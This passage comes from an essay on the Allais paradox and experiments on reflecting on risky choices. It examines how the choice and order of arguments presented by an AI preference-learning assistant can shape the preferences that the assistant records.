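# How AI-guided reflection can shape the preferences it is meant to correct

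## The Allais choices and what it means to reconsider them

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and philosophy, of how a rational person chooses when outcomes are uncertain. Many people make choices that break its rules, and some change their minds when somebody explains the conflict. Decision theorists have often taken this as a sign that the first choice was a mistake. An AI system that learns what a person wants can now explain the conflict and learn from the person's answer, so it matters how much the answer depends on the explanation. The classic example of such a conflict is a pair of problems that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in 1952.

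### Gambles, utility and axioms

A gamble is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A person might reasonably take $500,000 outright over a coin toss for $1,100,000, even though the toss pays $550,000 on average, so average payoff is a poor standard for judging whether a choice is rational. Expected utility theory instead uses utility, a number for how much a person wants an outcome, which need not rise in proportion to money. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability, and according to the theory, a rational person ranks gambles by that sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) explains that the utility scale has no natural zero or unit, so one can put the zero wherever it is convenient, much as with temperature.

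The theory restricts the pattern of a person's choices but not her tastes, such as how much she wants a second million. The restrictions come from a few axioms, or consistency rules. Under one of them, transitivity, a person who prefers f to g and g to h should not prefer h to f. In *Foundations of Statistics* (first edition 1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage (1972) proved that anyone who obeys a short list of such axioms chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. He valued the axioms mainly as a way "to police my own decisions for consistency", as one uses logic to check beliefs. He admitted that he could not refute someone who preferred her own taste to his postulates. He could only report that finding a cycle in his own preferences caused him the same discomfort as catching himself in a contradiction.

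Allais attacked an axiom called the sure-thing principle. Savage introduced it with the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and believes that the next presidential election affects its value. The businessman finds that he would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and also if he knew that the Democrat would win, so he should buy without knowing who will win. More formally, if two options give the same outcome when some event happens, replacing that shared outcome with a different shared outcome should not change the choice between them, since the shared outcome gives no reason to pick one over the other.

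Independence is the counterpart for lotteries, meaning gambles described only by their probabilities. If a person prefers one lottery to another, she should still prefer it after both are mixed in the same proportion with the same third lottery. Mongin (2019) points out in *The Allais paradox* that the two axioms are not mathematically equivalent, though people at the time often conflated them.

### The two problems

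Savage restated Allais's problems in dollars. Below, S marks the safer option and R the riskier one, and a prime marks the second problem. The entries are probabilities.

| Option | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| R | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| S′ | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| R′ | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

Many people choose S in the first problem because they don't want to take even a small risk of ending up with nothing when they could have a fortune for certain. Many of the same people choose R′ in the second because its prize is five times as large and the chance of winning is nearly the same. This pair of choices, SR′, is the Allais pattern. In the 1970s studies that Mongin reviews, between 27% and 61% of people violated the theory, and on Allais's own problems most violators chose SR′ rather than the opposite pair, RS′.

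No utility function fits SR′. Let a be the utility of $500,000, b the utility of $2,500,000, and 0 the utility of winning nothing.

1. S over R means that a > 0.10b + 0.89a.
2. Taking 0.89a from both sides leaves 0.11a > 0.10b.
3. R′ over S′ means that 0.10b > 0.11a.

The second and third lines contradict each other, whatever a and b are.

By the same algebra, the person should choose S and S′ if b is less than 1.1 times a, and R and R′ if b is more. The theory therefore allows a person to be very cautious or bold, but not cautious in the first problem and bold in the second.

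### Savage's second thoughts

In May 1952, Savage came to Paris to present his axioms at a conference on risk held by the CNRS, the French national research organisation. According to *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020), Allais asked him during a lunch break to make two choices between gambles, and Savage's answers violated one of his own axioms. The story is less well documented than its fame suggests. Mongin found no mention of the problems in the record of the conference discussions. Allais first published them in 1953, with prizes of 100 million and 500 million francs. The view that these were the problems he gave Savage is widespread and plausible, but not confirmed.

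Allais thought everyone already accepted that real people depart from expected utility. He was asking instead about the "rational man", and he held that a prudent person could choose S and R′ for good reasons.

Savage accepted the challenge and wrote that anyone who still holds such a pair of preferences "after thorough deliberation" must abandon or modify the sure-thing principle. He began his own deliberation by representing all four gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets.

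| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| R | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| S′ | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| R′ | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

The probabilities are the same as in the original problems. R, for instance, pays the large prize on 10 tickets in 100, $500,000 on 89, and nothing on 1. S′ pays out on 11 tickets and R′ on 10.

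In the last column, which covers tickets 12 to 100, S pays the same as R, and S′ pays the same as R′. Those tickets give no reason to choose either way, so Savage set them aside. On tickets 1 to 11, S is identical to S′ and R to R′, so both problems reduce to whether he would give up a gift of $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. Savage consulted his taste and found that he would keep the gift. He therefore still chose S in the first problem, but switched from R′ to S′ in the second. He felt that he had "corrected an error".

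That last step depended partly on his taste. The sure-thing principle requires the two answers to match, but it doesn't determine which of them should change. Somebody who looked at tickets 1 to 11 and liked the ten-in-eleven chance would keep R′ and switch from S to R, and she would satisfy the principle just as well.

Savage learned nothing new about the prizes or their probabilities between his first answer and his second, because the original wording already gave them all. He changed only how they were displayed. Dietrich and colleagues explain the reversal by what people tend to compare in each display. In the list of probabilities, R′ has a 0.90 chance of paying nothing and S′ a 0.89 chance, and the difference looks small. In the ticket table, with the last column set aside, people compare one losing ticket with none, and the same one per cent looks large.

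Savage's own illustration of an error in taste has this shape too. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which brings the bill to $2,228.41. Then he reflects that, if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it. Savage counts the temptation as the error. But he does not explain, as Dietrich and colleagues object, why looking at the $93.85 by itself is the right way to see it and looking at it beside the price of the car is the wrong way. He also admitted that he still felt "an intuitive attraction" to his first answers. On their reading he endorsed S′ because he approved of the display in which he came to prefer it. That was natural enough for him, since his whole theory describes choices as tables of this kind. (Whether such an endorsement uncovers a true preference that was there all along is a further dispute.)

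Savage's table also specifies which tickets yield which outcomes, a detail the original problems left open. The same gambles can be arranged differently. For example, S′ could still win on tickets 1 to 11 while R′ wins on tickets 91 to 100. Every probability stays the same, but the two options now share an outcome only on tickets 12 to 90. This breaks the match with the first problem, so the sure-thing principle alone no longer ties the two choices together. To restore the tie, one has to assume that only the probabilities of the outcomes matter, not how the outcomes line up ticket by ticket. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) calls this the reduction principle and suggests that the dispute over independence can be recast as one about this principle and transitivity. Many people would probably accept the principle if asked, but someone who changes her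 mind on seeing Savage's table has relied on it without being asked whether she accepts it.

### Gilboa's test

Savage was judging his own choices. In *Questions in Decision Theory*, the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa (2010) offers a test for anyone's choices, with the person who made them as the final judge. If she wants to change her choices after seeing an analysis of them, they were irrational for her. If she does not, they were rational. The analysis may contain only theoretical arguments, not new facts, so regretting a bet because it lost does not count.

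The test has a practical purpose. If most people who choose SR′ want to change once they have heard the case for the axiom, it makes sense to teach them the theory, because they will then choose better by their own standards. If they don't want to change, the theory has failed as a standard and theorists should revise it. Gilboa accepts that the test has some odd consequences. Suppose that two people give the Allais answers and a theorist explains independence to both. If one understands and wants to switch, while the other understands nothing and doesn't, the test implies that the first person was irrational and the second was rational.

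This is an attractive way to settle an old dispute, since it replaces the theorist's authority with evidence about what people think on reflection. But it assumes that there is a single analysis for people to reflect on. The Allais problems have at least four, namely the three lines of algebra, the ticket table, the story of the businessman and Allais's own case for prudence. Someone could present any of them fairly, without false statements, new facts about the gambles or pressure.

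Suppose a woman has chosen S and R′. She would switch to S′ if she saw only the ticket table, but would keep R′ if she heard a good defence of her choices before seeing the table. By Gilboa's test, R′ was a mistake if she sees only the table but not if she hears the defence first, even though her initial choices are the same in both cases.

The woman's *revised choice* is the one she makes after somebody asks her to reconsider. The *reflection procedure* is everything between her first choice and the revised one, including the arguments, their order and wording, the display, and the person or system that presents the arguments. Gilboa's test has a definite answer for her only if every fair procedure would lead her to the same revised choice. If different fair procedures would lead her to different choices, her revision is *procedure-dependent*, and whether her first choice counts as a mistake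 depends on the procedure as well as on her.

Other people might not all end up where Savage did. Dietrich and colleagues imagine leading someone who knows no decision theory through his steps. She may agree with each one and find herself with two conflicting preferences, one of which then fades. The one that fades may not be the preference for R′, and even if it is, it may return when she looks at the list of probabilities again. In *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa (2014) treats unease or embarrassment on seeing the analysis as the sign of irrationality. He concedes that it is unclear how to measure that unease, or whether the expression of it can be manipulated. He also conjectures that most people would disown framing effects, meaning choices that change with the description of the options, because none of his students had ever defended theirs. If he is right, the test is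 awkward to apply to Savage, whose correction also came from a change of description.

One could reply that only the best procedures should count. That may be right, but the person's own verdict can't settle which procedures are best, because it varies with the procedure, so some other standard is needed. One could also reply that this kind of dependence might be rare. Experiments can test this, and experimenters have begun to vary the arguments that people see.

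### When the explainer is also the learner

A preference learner is an AI system that infers what a person wants from her choices or feedback and acts on what it infers. One established method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the reward function (a numerical summary of preferences) that her behaviour seems to serve. It assumes that she acts more or less optimally. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) call this assumption a big limitation when the person is still learning what to do. The Allais pattern is hard for such a system to interpret if it also assumes expected utility, because no utility function makes both S and R′ optimal. The system has to treat one of the two choices as noise or ask her again.

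Working systems already record when users change their minds. In the video-editing tool from *Designing with Cinematic Language* (2026), a component called the Preference Learner uses people's selections, edits, confirmations and reversions as evidence of their taste. It combines evidence from several sessions so that one stray decision isn't treated as a settled preference, and it asks the user to confirm a preference before applying it to a new task.

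Other systems ask a language model for judgments such as how much a person would pay for an item, fit a utility function to the answers, and use that function to choose actions. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on flights, apartments and hotels and found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. These were the models' judgments, not people's own choices, but the designer faces a similar problem because the system needs one consistent function and the data do not supply it.

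A natural remedy is to ask the person to reconsider. Suppose a user picks S and R′, and an assistant that helps with her financial decisions points out the conflict, draws the ticket table and asks whether she would like to choose again. She switches from R′ to S′, so the assistant records S and S′ as her preferences and infers that b is less than 1.1 times a. With a different explanation, she might have switched from S to R instead, and the assistant would have inferred that b is more than 1.1 times a. If the assistant later has to choose for her between $500,000 outright and ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000, it will take the $500,000 if it made the first inference and the gamble if it made the second.

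Savage chose his own table and persuaded only himself. In AI-guided reflection, the system chooses the explanation, records the user's choice and acts on it. If it records only the revised choice and not what led to it, a user who has spotted her own mistake looks the same as one who has gone along with the assistant. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found a similar problem with no persuader involved. The study asked laypeople to decide hypothetical kidney allocations over a period of days. Their preferences shifted, but the choices alone did not show why, so the paper recommends that future systems also ask users for their reasons.

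## How the choice and order of arguments change the outcome

Someone who switches from R′ to S′ after reading Savage's argument might have switched without it. People often answer the same question differently on different occasions, and reconsidering can change an answer even when nobody has offered a reason. To measure an argument's effect, an experimenter needs to know how often people switch when they reconsider without one.

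### Reconsidering without an argument

Economists call this learning by thought, as opposed to learning by experience, in which people also see how their gambles turn out. Van de Kuilen and Wakker (2006) compared the two using common-ratio problems, which are closely related to the Allais problems. In a typical example, a person chooses between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000. She then chooses again with both chances divided by four, so the options are a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. The second problem is equivalent to a 25% chance of facing the first and a 75% chance of getting nothing, so independence requires her to choose the same prize both times. Many people instead choose the sure $3,000 in the first problem and the $4,000 gamble in the second.

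Fifty-two people each answered fifteen pairs of common-ratio problems. The number who violated independence fell from 12 on the first pair to 6 on the last among the 26 who received feedback, and from 18 to 16 among the 26 who could only think.

Thought alone barely changed the number of people who violated independence, but most individuals switched. The raw choices in *Data Van de Kuilen & Wakker (2006)* show that, in the group without feedback, ten of the 18 people who violated independence on the first pair complied on the last, while all eight who had complied violated it. Two answers per person, so many rounds apart and in so small a group, are poor evidence of anyone's settled preferences. Still, 18 of the 26 people switched while the number of violators fell only from 18 to 16, so a stable total does not show that individual choices are stable.

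A larger experiment found more improvement. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, showed 308 people in Britain and Germany the same 15 menus of lotteries five times, without feedback or arguments. By the last round, 40% chose as expected utility theory requires, nearly twice as many as in the first. Violations of independence also became less common. Those who learned to comply scored higher on cognitive ability tests than those who did not.

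Two things limit how far this result applies to Allais's problems. The lotteries that tested independence lacked the extreme prizes and probabilities of his problems, and no option was certain, so people were never tempted by a sure fortune. Decision times also fell over the rounds. Some people may have worked out what they wanted, but others may have settled on a quick rule such as "take the safer one", which also produces consistent choices.

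In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) conclude from the wider literature that reconsidering earlier choices tends to bring people closer to expected utility. Some of the studies they cite gave people the same problems over several rounds, as in Birnbaum and Schmidt's *The Impact of Learning by Thought on Violations of Independence and Coalescing* (2015), while others let people revise their first decisions, as in Breig and Feldman's *Revealing Risky Mistakes through Revisions* (2024). This drift towards the theory is the baseline for judging an argument's effect, and its size varies considerably between experiments. The drift may explain part of any fall in violations after people read Savage's argument, but a rise after they read Allais's argument would mean the argument had worked against it.

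### An argument against each person's own choices

Kenneth MacCrimmon was the first experimenter to put such arguments to people, in a 1968 study that Mongin describes. After his subjects, 38 business people, had made their choices, he gave them two written answers that supposedly came from other participants. One defended RR′ with a version of independence, and the other defended SR′ by appeal to the value of certainty. The subjects said which answer they preferred and why. He later interviewed them in person, and in the interviews they shifted towards the axiom. But a subject may hear a reason to change when the interviewer only means to clarify something.

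Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky dropped the interview for this reason. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), they asked 29 people to choose, read an argument and choose again. People who had obeyed the sure-thing principle read a case for Allais's answers, and people who had broken it read a case for Savage's. The second time, 17 of the 29 gave Allais's answers (SR′). If Savage's experience were typical, most of them would have given those answers up. But the money was imaginary, and 29 people are too few for a reliable estimate.

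In a third study from the period, Herbert Moskowitz (1974) let subjects discuss the reasons among themselves before they chose again. Their choices moved towards expected utility, though a significant proportion kept the Allais pattern. The three experiments differed in too many ways for anyone to tell which difference affected the results.

Almost fifty years after Slovic and Tversky, Stephen Humphrey and Nina-Yasmin Kruse repeated their test with 147 people in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom Now?* (2024). Each subject made 30 choices between lotteries, two of which formed an Allais-type pair. The computer then showed those two problems with the subject's own answers and one argument against those answers. The subject answered both problems again, and at the end a random draw picked one of the 32 choices to be played for real money.

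Subjects saw a strip of tickets numbered 1 to 100, much like the table that had changed Savage's mind. Tickets 26 to 100 paid the same whichever option a person chose. Although subjects had this display from the start, 60 of the 147 violated the sure-thing principle in the first round.

| First pair of choices | Argument read | Complied afterwards | Violated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied (87 people) | Allais's | 54 | 33 |
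| Violated (60 people) | Savage's | 32 | 28 |

Subjects violated the principle at the same rate before and after the arguments, 41%, but the balance between the two kinds of violation changed. In the first round, SR′ and the opposite violation, RS′, were about equally common, so there was no systematic Allais pattern. In the second round, 61 people violated the principle, 50 by choosing SR′ and 11 by choosing RS′. A procedure meant to help people correct their mistakes had produced the pattern that theorists since Savage have tried to explain away.

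We can't tell from the table's totals alone how persuasive the two arguments are, because similar totals could arise without any persuasion. If nobody had read the arguments and each person had chosen again at random, with the same 59% chance of complying that the whole group showed the first time, about 36 of the violators would have complied and about 36 of the compliers would have violated. The actual figures, 32 and 33, are slightly lower. Most people are presumably more consistent than that, but choices in the common-ratio experiment still varied a lot.

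The direction of the changes is better evidence. Of the 33 compliers who began to violate the principle, 31 switched to SR′, the pattern that Allais's argument defends, and only two to RS′. Careless re-choosing should have split them roughly evenly, as carelessness presumably had in the first round. So Allais's argument almost certainly moved people. There is no such check for Savage's argument. Sixteen people switched to compliance from SR′ and another 16 from RS′, but people who had merely slipped the first time would also have switched to compliance when they looked again.

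Savage's argument persuaded at least as large a share of the people it could have moved as Allais's did. Of the 87 people who began in compliance, 31 (36%) moved to SR′, while 16 of the 33 who began at SR′ (48%) moved to compliance. Humphrey and Kruse conclude that Allais's argument was more persuasive because 31 people moved in its direction and only 16 moved the other way, but more than twice as many people were in a position to make the first move.

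The experiment's main weakness is that no group reconsidered without an argument. The presentation of the problems also changed between rounds. In the first round, the two problems appeared in random order among 28 others, and many subjects may not have noticed that they were related. In the second, subjects saw them together with their own earlier answers, and some may have switched because of that alone.

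Some people who stood firm may not have weighed the argument and rejected it. Mongin warns that people who repeat their choices after reading reasons may do so out of inertia. He suggests giving them new problems in the second round, so that sticking to a rule takes some thought. The 28 people who still violated the principle after reading Savage's argument probably include some who disagreed with it, some who didn't understand it and some who didn't bother to think about it.

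In a follow-up, *The Normative Force of Savage's Axiom and the Allais Paradoxes* (2025), Humphrey and Kruse again presented people with arguments about their own choices. According to Herweg and colleagues, participants in both studies often kept choices that violated the axiom, and Humphrey and Kruse take this to mean that people find the violations reasonable in context. The second study makes it less likely that the first result was due to the particular gambles used. It does not show how many participants would have made different final choices if they had read a different argument.

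### Choosing who reads which argument

Humphrey and Kruse gave everyone an argument against their own choices, but an adviser could be less even-handed. An adviser's *argument policy* is its rule for deciding which arguments to show to whom, and in what order. The experiment's figures allow a rough estimate of how other policies would have affected the same 147 people.

Suppose first that the adviser shows Savage's argument to the 60 violators and shows the 87 compliers nothing. In the experiment, 28 of the violators kept violating after they read it. If the compliers repeat their first choices, the total is 28 violations out of 147, or 19%.

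Now suppose the adviser shows Allais's argument only to the compliers. In the experiment, 33 compliers began to violate. If the 60 violators repeat their choices, there are 93 violators out of 147, or 63%.

| Argument policy | Violations afterwards | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| No argument for anyone | 60 | 41% |
| Savage's argument for violators only | 28 | 19% |
| Allais's argument for compliers only | 93 | 63% |
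| An opposing argument for everyone | 61 | 41% |

An observer who saw only the revised choices would conclude from one policy's results that four in five people accept the sure-thing principle, and from another's that nearly two in three reject it.

The calculation assumes that people who read no argument repeat their choices, but the evidence on silent reconsideration makes this doubtful. Suppose the adviser asks everyone to choose again and that, without reading any argument, a share u of compliers would begin to violate and a share v of violators would stop.

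1. With Savage's argument for violators only, the number of violations is 28 + 87u.
2. With Allais's argument for compliers only, it is 33 + 60(1 − v), or 93 − 60v.
3. The gap between the two policies is 65 − 87u − 60v.

If one person in ten in each group would change unprompted, the two policies give about 25% and 59%. If one in four would, they give about 34% and 53%. The gap closes completely when u is 38% and v is 53%, the rates at which people switched after reading the arguments. The arguments would then have had no effect on the totals, though it would still be hard to explain why nearly all the new violators chose SR′. Nobody has measured u and v for these problems, so the true gap could be anywhere from zero to the full 44 percentage points.

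The assumption is unnecessary if the adviser asks people to choose again only when it has an argument to give them, as will usually be the case. Everyone else's first choice stays on record. If the people who read an argument respond as they did in the experiment, the records then contain 28 violations under the first policy and 93 under the second. Whether those people changed their choices because of the argument or because they were choosing a second time, the adviser has shaped the result by deciding whose choices to reopen.

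A developer could also very easily adopt the first of these policies by accident. A developer who wants an assistant to catch inconsistent choices will probably program it to speak up only when it finds one. It then shows Savage's argument to everyone who chose SR′ or RS′, and never shows Allais's to anyone who chose SS′ or RR′. The records can come out at 19% without anyone deciding to favour expected utility. Herweg and colleagues guarded against something similar in their experiment by letting people revisit all their choices, including those that didn't conflict with any others.

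The size of these effects is uncertain because the subjects were volunteers from one German university's pool and the experiment used only one pair of gambles. Some subjects may have switched to please the experimenter, although Kruse found in her doctoral thesis that people who read both arguments were about as likely to switch as people who read one. Her finding also suggests that the remedy of adding the opposing argument does not automatically keep people from switching.

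### Which argument comes first

An adviser that presents both sides still has to put one first. Some of the clearest evidence that order can sway even careful thinkers comes from moral philosophy. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave pairs of well-known moral cases to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities, and varied which case came first. In one pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Someone can save them in one case by diverting the trolley to a track where it will kill one person, and in the other by pushing a man into its path.

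Most people find the pushing worse, but those who judged the pushing case first were more likely to rate the two cases alike. Order effects were about as large among the philosophers as in the other groups. Schwitzgebel and Cushman then asked about general principles, such as the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm as a side effect differently from harm as a means. The order of the earlier cases substantially changed how many philosophers endorsed the principles.

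Someone who learns that her two Allais answers conflict is in a similar position, because she has to decide which one to change. If she tends to keep whichever answer she considers first, starting with the first problem would favour SS′ and starting with the second would favour RR′. Both results obey the axiom, so an experiment that only counted violations would not distinguish them, but a system that estimated her attitude to risk would produce different estimates.

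In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman report that order effects did not shrink when they made participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said that they were experts on the issue or had already held a stable opinion on it. The participants made judgments about lives rather than money, and the studies varied the order of cases, not of arguments. Still, the results make it hard to assume that an intelligent person with time to think is immune to order effects.

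In persuasion experiments, the first argument is more persuasive in some conditions and the last in others. In *Recency and Primacy in Persuasion as a Function of the Timing of Speeches and Measurements* (1959), Norman Miller and Donald Campbell presented people with the two sides of a court case about damages. The first side was more persuasive when people heard both in one sitting and gave their opinion a week later, but the second was more persuasive when they heard it a week after the first and gave their opinion immediately. Forgetting explains much of this, since in the second arrangement people remember the side they have just heard better than the one they heard a week earlier.

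Curtis Haugtvedt and Duane Wegener found in *Message Order Effects in Persuasion* (1994) that the first message had more influence when the topic was personally relevant to people, and the second had more when it was not. One explanation is that people think harder about a relevant topic, so they form a definite view from the first message and then use it to resist the second.

This gives no clear prediction for the Allais problems. Someone deciding about her own savings should be paying attention, which favours the first argument. But if she reads both arguments within a few minutes and answers at once, Miller and Campbell's results give little reason to expect any effect of order. An assistant that returns to the subject over several weeks could use order to favour its preferred argument, by leaving a gap before presenting it and asking for a decision immediately afterwards.

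No experimenter seems to have tested this by varying the order of Savage's and Allais's arguments. Mongin mentions no such comparison in his detailed review of the early experiments, and Humphrey and Kruse's subjects read only one argument each. The closest test is a second experiment by Slovic and Tversky. In their first experiment, people chose before reading any arguments, and most ended with the Allais pattern. In the second, 39 new people received the same problems and arguments but rated the arguments before choosing. Their ratings tended to favour Allais's arguments, but their choices clearly followed expected utility.

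Slovic and Tversky could not reconcile the two results and drew no overall conclusion. People who have already chosen SR′ may feel committed to it and defend it against an argument they would have accepted earlier. But the subjects in the second experiment also rated the reasons on a scale, which may have changed how they thought about them, and both groups were small. Mongin regrets that Tversky then gave up this kind of experiment, because the conflicting results were a reason to run more. Mongin suggests varying the prompts to reflection, for instance by having people deliberate alone or in a group, and comparing the results.

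Besides the appeal to certainty, Allais had another argument, reconstructed by Mongin, that gives a reason to expect order to matter here. According to this argument, the chances in a gamble complement one another, so one cannot judge some of them apart from the rest. In Savage's table, how one should judge eleven tickets that pay $500,000 would depend on whether the other 89 also pay $500,000 or pay nothing. This is an objection to the step at which Savage set tickets 12 to 100 aside. A person who hears it before she sees the table has a reason not to take that step, while a person who hears it afterwards has already taken the step and has to go back on something that seemed obvious a minute ago.

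Allais might have replied that someone whose answer depends on who spoke first is not yet a good test of anything. On Mongin's reading, Allais's "rational man" chooses so reflectively that he will not change his mind later, even when an opponent argues with him. By that demanding standard, a person swayed by the order of arguments has not finished deliberating, and neither had Savage at lunch in Paris.

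### Defending a choice one never made

Besides hearing an adviser's reasons, people supply their own, and a series of Swedish experiments found that they can do so quite readily for choices they did not make. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. In the other cases they explained the choice, sometimes citing features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

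People can also be led to defend the opposite of a moral view they have just stated. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked 160 people how far they agreed with a set of moral statements. The researchers then covertly reversed the meaning of two statements, so that a person who had agreed with a statement appeared to have agreed with its opposite. They found that 69% of participants accepted at least one altered statement as their own, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once.

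The change can outlast the conversation. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), Johansson and colleagues had people choose between the same pairs of faces twice. People who didn't notice that their first choice had been swapped for the face they rejected became more likely to choose the rejected face the second time. Strandberg and colleagues found a similar shift in political opinions in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018). They altered some of the participants' answers, then asked one group only to verify the answers and another to give arguments for them as well. Participants corrected only about half of the alterations. A week later, their opinions were still closer to the false answers, and had moved considerably further in the group that gave arguments.

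These experiments used deception, unlike the reflection experiments, and did not involve Allais's gambles. People may keep better track of a decision about $500,000 than of a preference between two strangers' faces. But the results count against two natural ways of checking that a revised choice is sincere. One is to ask the person to confirm it, as the video-editing tool described earlier does. Participants in the political study had that chance and accepted about half of the false answers. The other is to ask for her reasons. If an assistant wrongly records that a user prefers S′ and then asks her to explain why, explaining may cause her to prefer it.

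## How wording, display and counting change whether people accept an axiom

An adviser who uses written arguments has a lot of control over what people read. An experimenter can instead confront people with principles they have already accepted. Nielsen and Rehbeck did this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022) and found much stronger support for the axioms than Slovic and Tversky or Humphrey and Kruse had. But experimenters who later changed the wording, the display of the gambles or the method of counting found weaker support, and in one case the opposite result.

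### Accepting an axiom before breaking it

The experiment had 110 subjects, most of them undergraduates at Ohio State University, and three stages.

1. The subject looked at 18 rules for choosing between gambles, one at a time. Coloured circles stood for gambles whose details she did not know. The picture for transitivity, for example, showed her choosing A over B and B over C, and the rule then choosing A over C for her. She decided whether she wanted each rule to make such choices for her or preferred to make them herself.
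2. She made 33 choices between gambles. Many of the problems came from earlier experiments in which people had often broken the axioms.
3. The computer showed her each conflict between a rule she had selected and the gambles she had chosen, and explained what the rule would have chosen instead. She could change her gambles, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

Any of these decisions could determine her pay. If a roll of dice picked a rule she had selected, the experimenters used it to choose which of some gambles she played. So she had reason to select a rule only if she was happy for it to apply to any set of gambles. Nobody argued for or against the rules. People were meant to "give themselves advice" instead of taking it from an expert.

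Six of the 18 rules were axioms. Another six, the control axioms, were their opposites. The opposite of transitivity, for instance, chooses C over A for someone who prefers A to B and B to C. Nielsen and Rehbeck added the last six, which were meaningless, to make subjects less likely to notice that the others came in pairs.

On average, about 85% of subjects selected an axiom and about 10% selected its opposite. Subjects who selected an axiom were no more likely to obey it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not selected it. The table shows what happened when the computer pointed out the conflicts. In the remaining cases, people mostly left the conflict as it was.

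| Axiom | What it requires | Selected it | Conflicts | Changed gambles to fit | Dropped the axiom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | Someone who picks p from p, q and r also picks p from p and q | 83% | 63 | 78% | 2% |
| Transitivity | Someone who picks p over q and q over r picks p over r | 83% | 41 | 66% | 5% |
| Consistency | The same pair always gets the same choice | 85% | 52 | 79% | 0% |
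| Dominance | A gamble with better chances of reaching every prize level wins | 90% | 194 | 29% | 21% |
| Independence | Mixing both gambles with a third changes nothing | 83% | 96 | 34% | 16% |
| Branch independence | Replacing a part that both gambles share changes nothing | 82% | 22 | 55% | 0% |
| All six | | 85% | 468 | 47% | 13% |

When subjects resolved a conflict between their gambles and their rules by changing one or the other, they changed the gambles 79% of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that the original gambles were mistakes by the subjects' own standards. This test is close to Gilboa's, but it relies on the subject's own earlier endorsement instead of a theorist's analysis.

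The opposite rules provide a baseline that the experiments with written arguments lacked. This matters because some people might change their gambles to fit any rule they had clicked on, however silly. When subjects resolved a conflict with one of the opposite rules, they changed their gambles to fit it 36% of the time. The support for the axioms is therefore the difference between 79% and 36%, since a good part of the 79% might have appeared for any rule.

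The average also depends on how many problems the experimenters included for each axiom. Dominance accounts for 194 of the 468 conflicts, mainly because it had four problems and people broke it so often. Weighting each axiom equally raises the share of conflicts in which people changed their gambles from 47% to 57%, and lowers the share in which they dropped the axiom from 13% to 7%. The unequal weighting therefore lowers the measured acceptance of the axioms here, but with other problems it could just as easily have raised it.

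Dominance is also a warning against treating a refusal to revise as a considered rejection. The problems had this form:

| Gamble | First line | Second line | Third line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% chance of $2 | 5% chance of $16 | 85% chance of $19 |
| B | 5% chance of $2 | 5% chance of $3 | 90% chance of $19 |

B is at least as likely as A to pay any given amount or more, and more likely to pay the top prize, so it is hard to think of a good reason to prefer A. A is tempting to someone who compares the gambles line by line and sees $16 against $3. Yet people who had selected the dominance rule left nearly half of these conflicts alone and corrected only 29%.

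People who did not correct their choices may not have understood the explanation. Nielsen and Rehbeck illustrated dominance with mixtures of gambles, which are harder to understand than a choice between two options, and the three axioms that involve mixtures (dominance, independence and branch independence) had the lowest rates of correction. A clearer illustration might have led to many more corrections without changing what people wanted.

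### The same rate for an axiom and its opposite

The result spread quickly. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) examined 86 works that cite the result and found that 55 used it as evidence or motivation for treating violations as mistakes. They then reanalysed the original data. The 79% and 36% figures come from only 346 of the 1,870 observations, because a person is included only if she selected a rule, broke it and resolved the conflict. Someone who did this many times is also counted many times.

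Bayle and colleagues instead calculated the share of each rule's violations that each person corrected, and accounted for several figures coming from the same person. Across all six axioms, people still corrected their gambles more often to fit the axioms than to fit their opposites. When each axiom was tested separately, however, the difference was reliable only for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. Under the original method, it was also reliable for branch independence.

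The other results are not all equally strong evidence against the axioms. Subjects corrected 79% of their conflicts with consistency, but so few people selected its opposite that the experiment recorded only seven conflicts with that opposite, too few for a comparison to show much. The missing effect for consistency could easily be due to a lack of data.

Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online experiment with 500 people on independence alone, so there is much more data on that axiom. When people saw it in the abstract, three-quarters selected independence and one-quarter selected its opposite. But this preference disappeared when they had to resolve a conflict.

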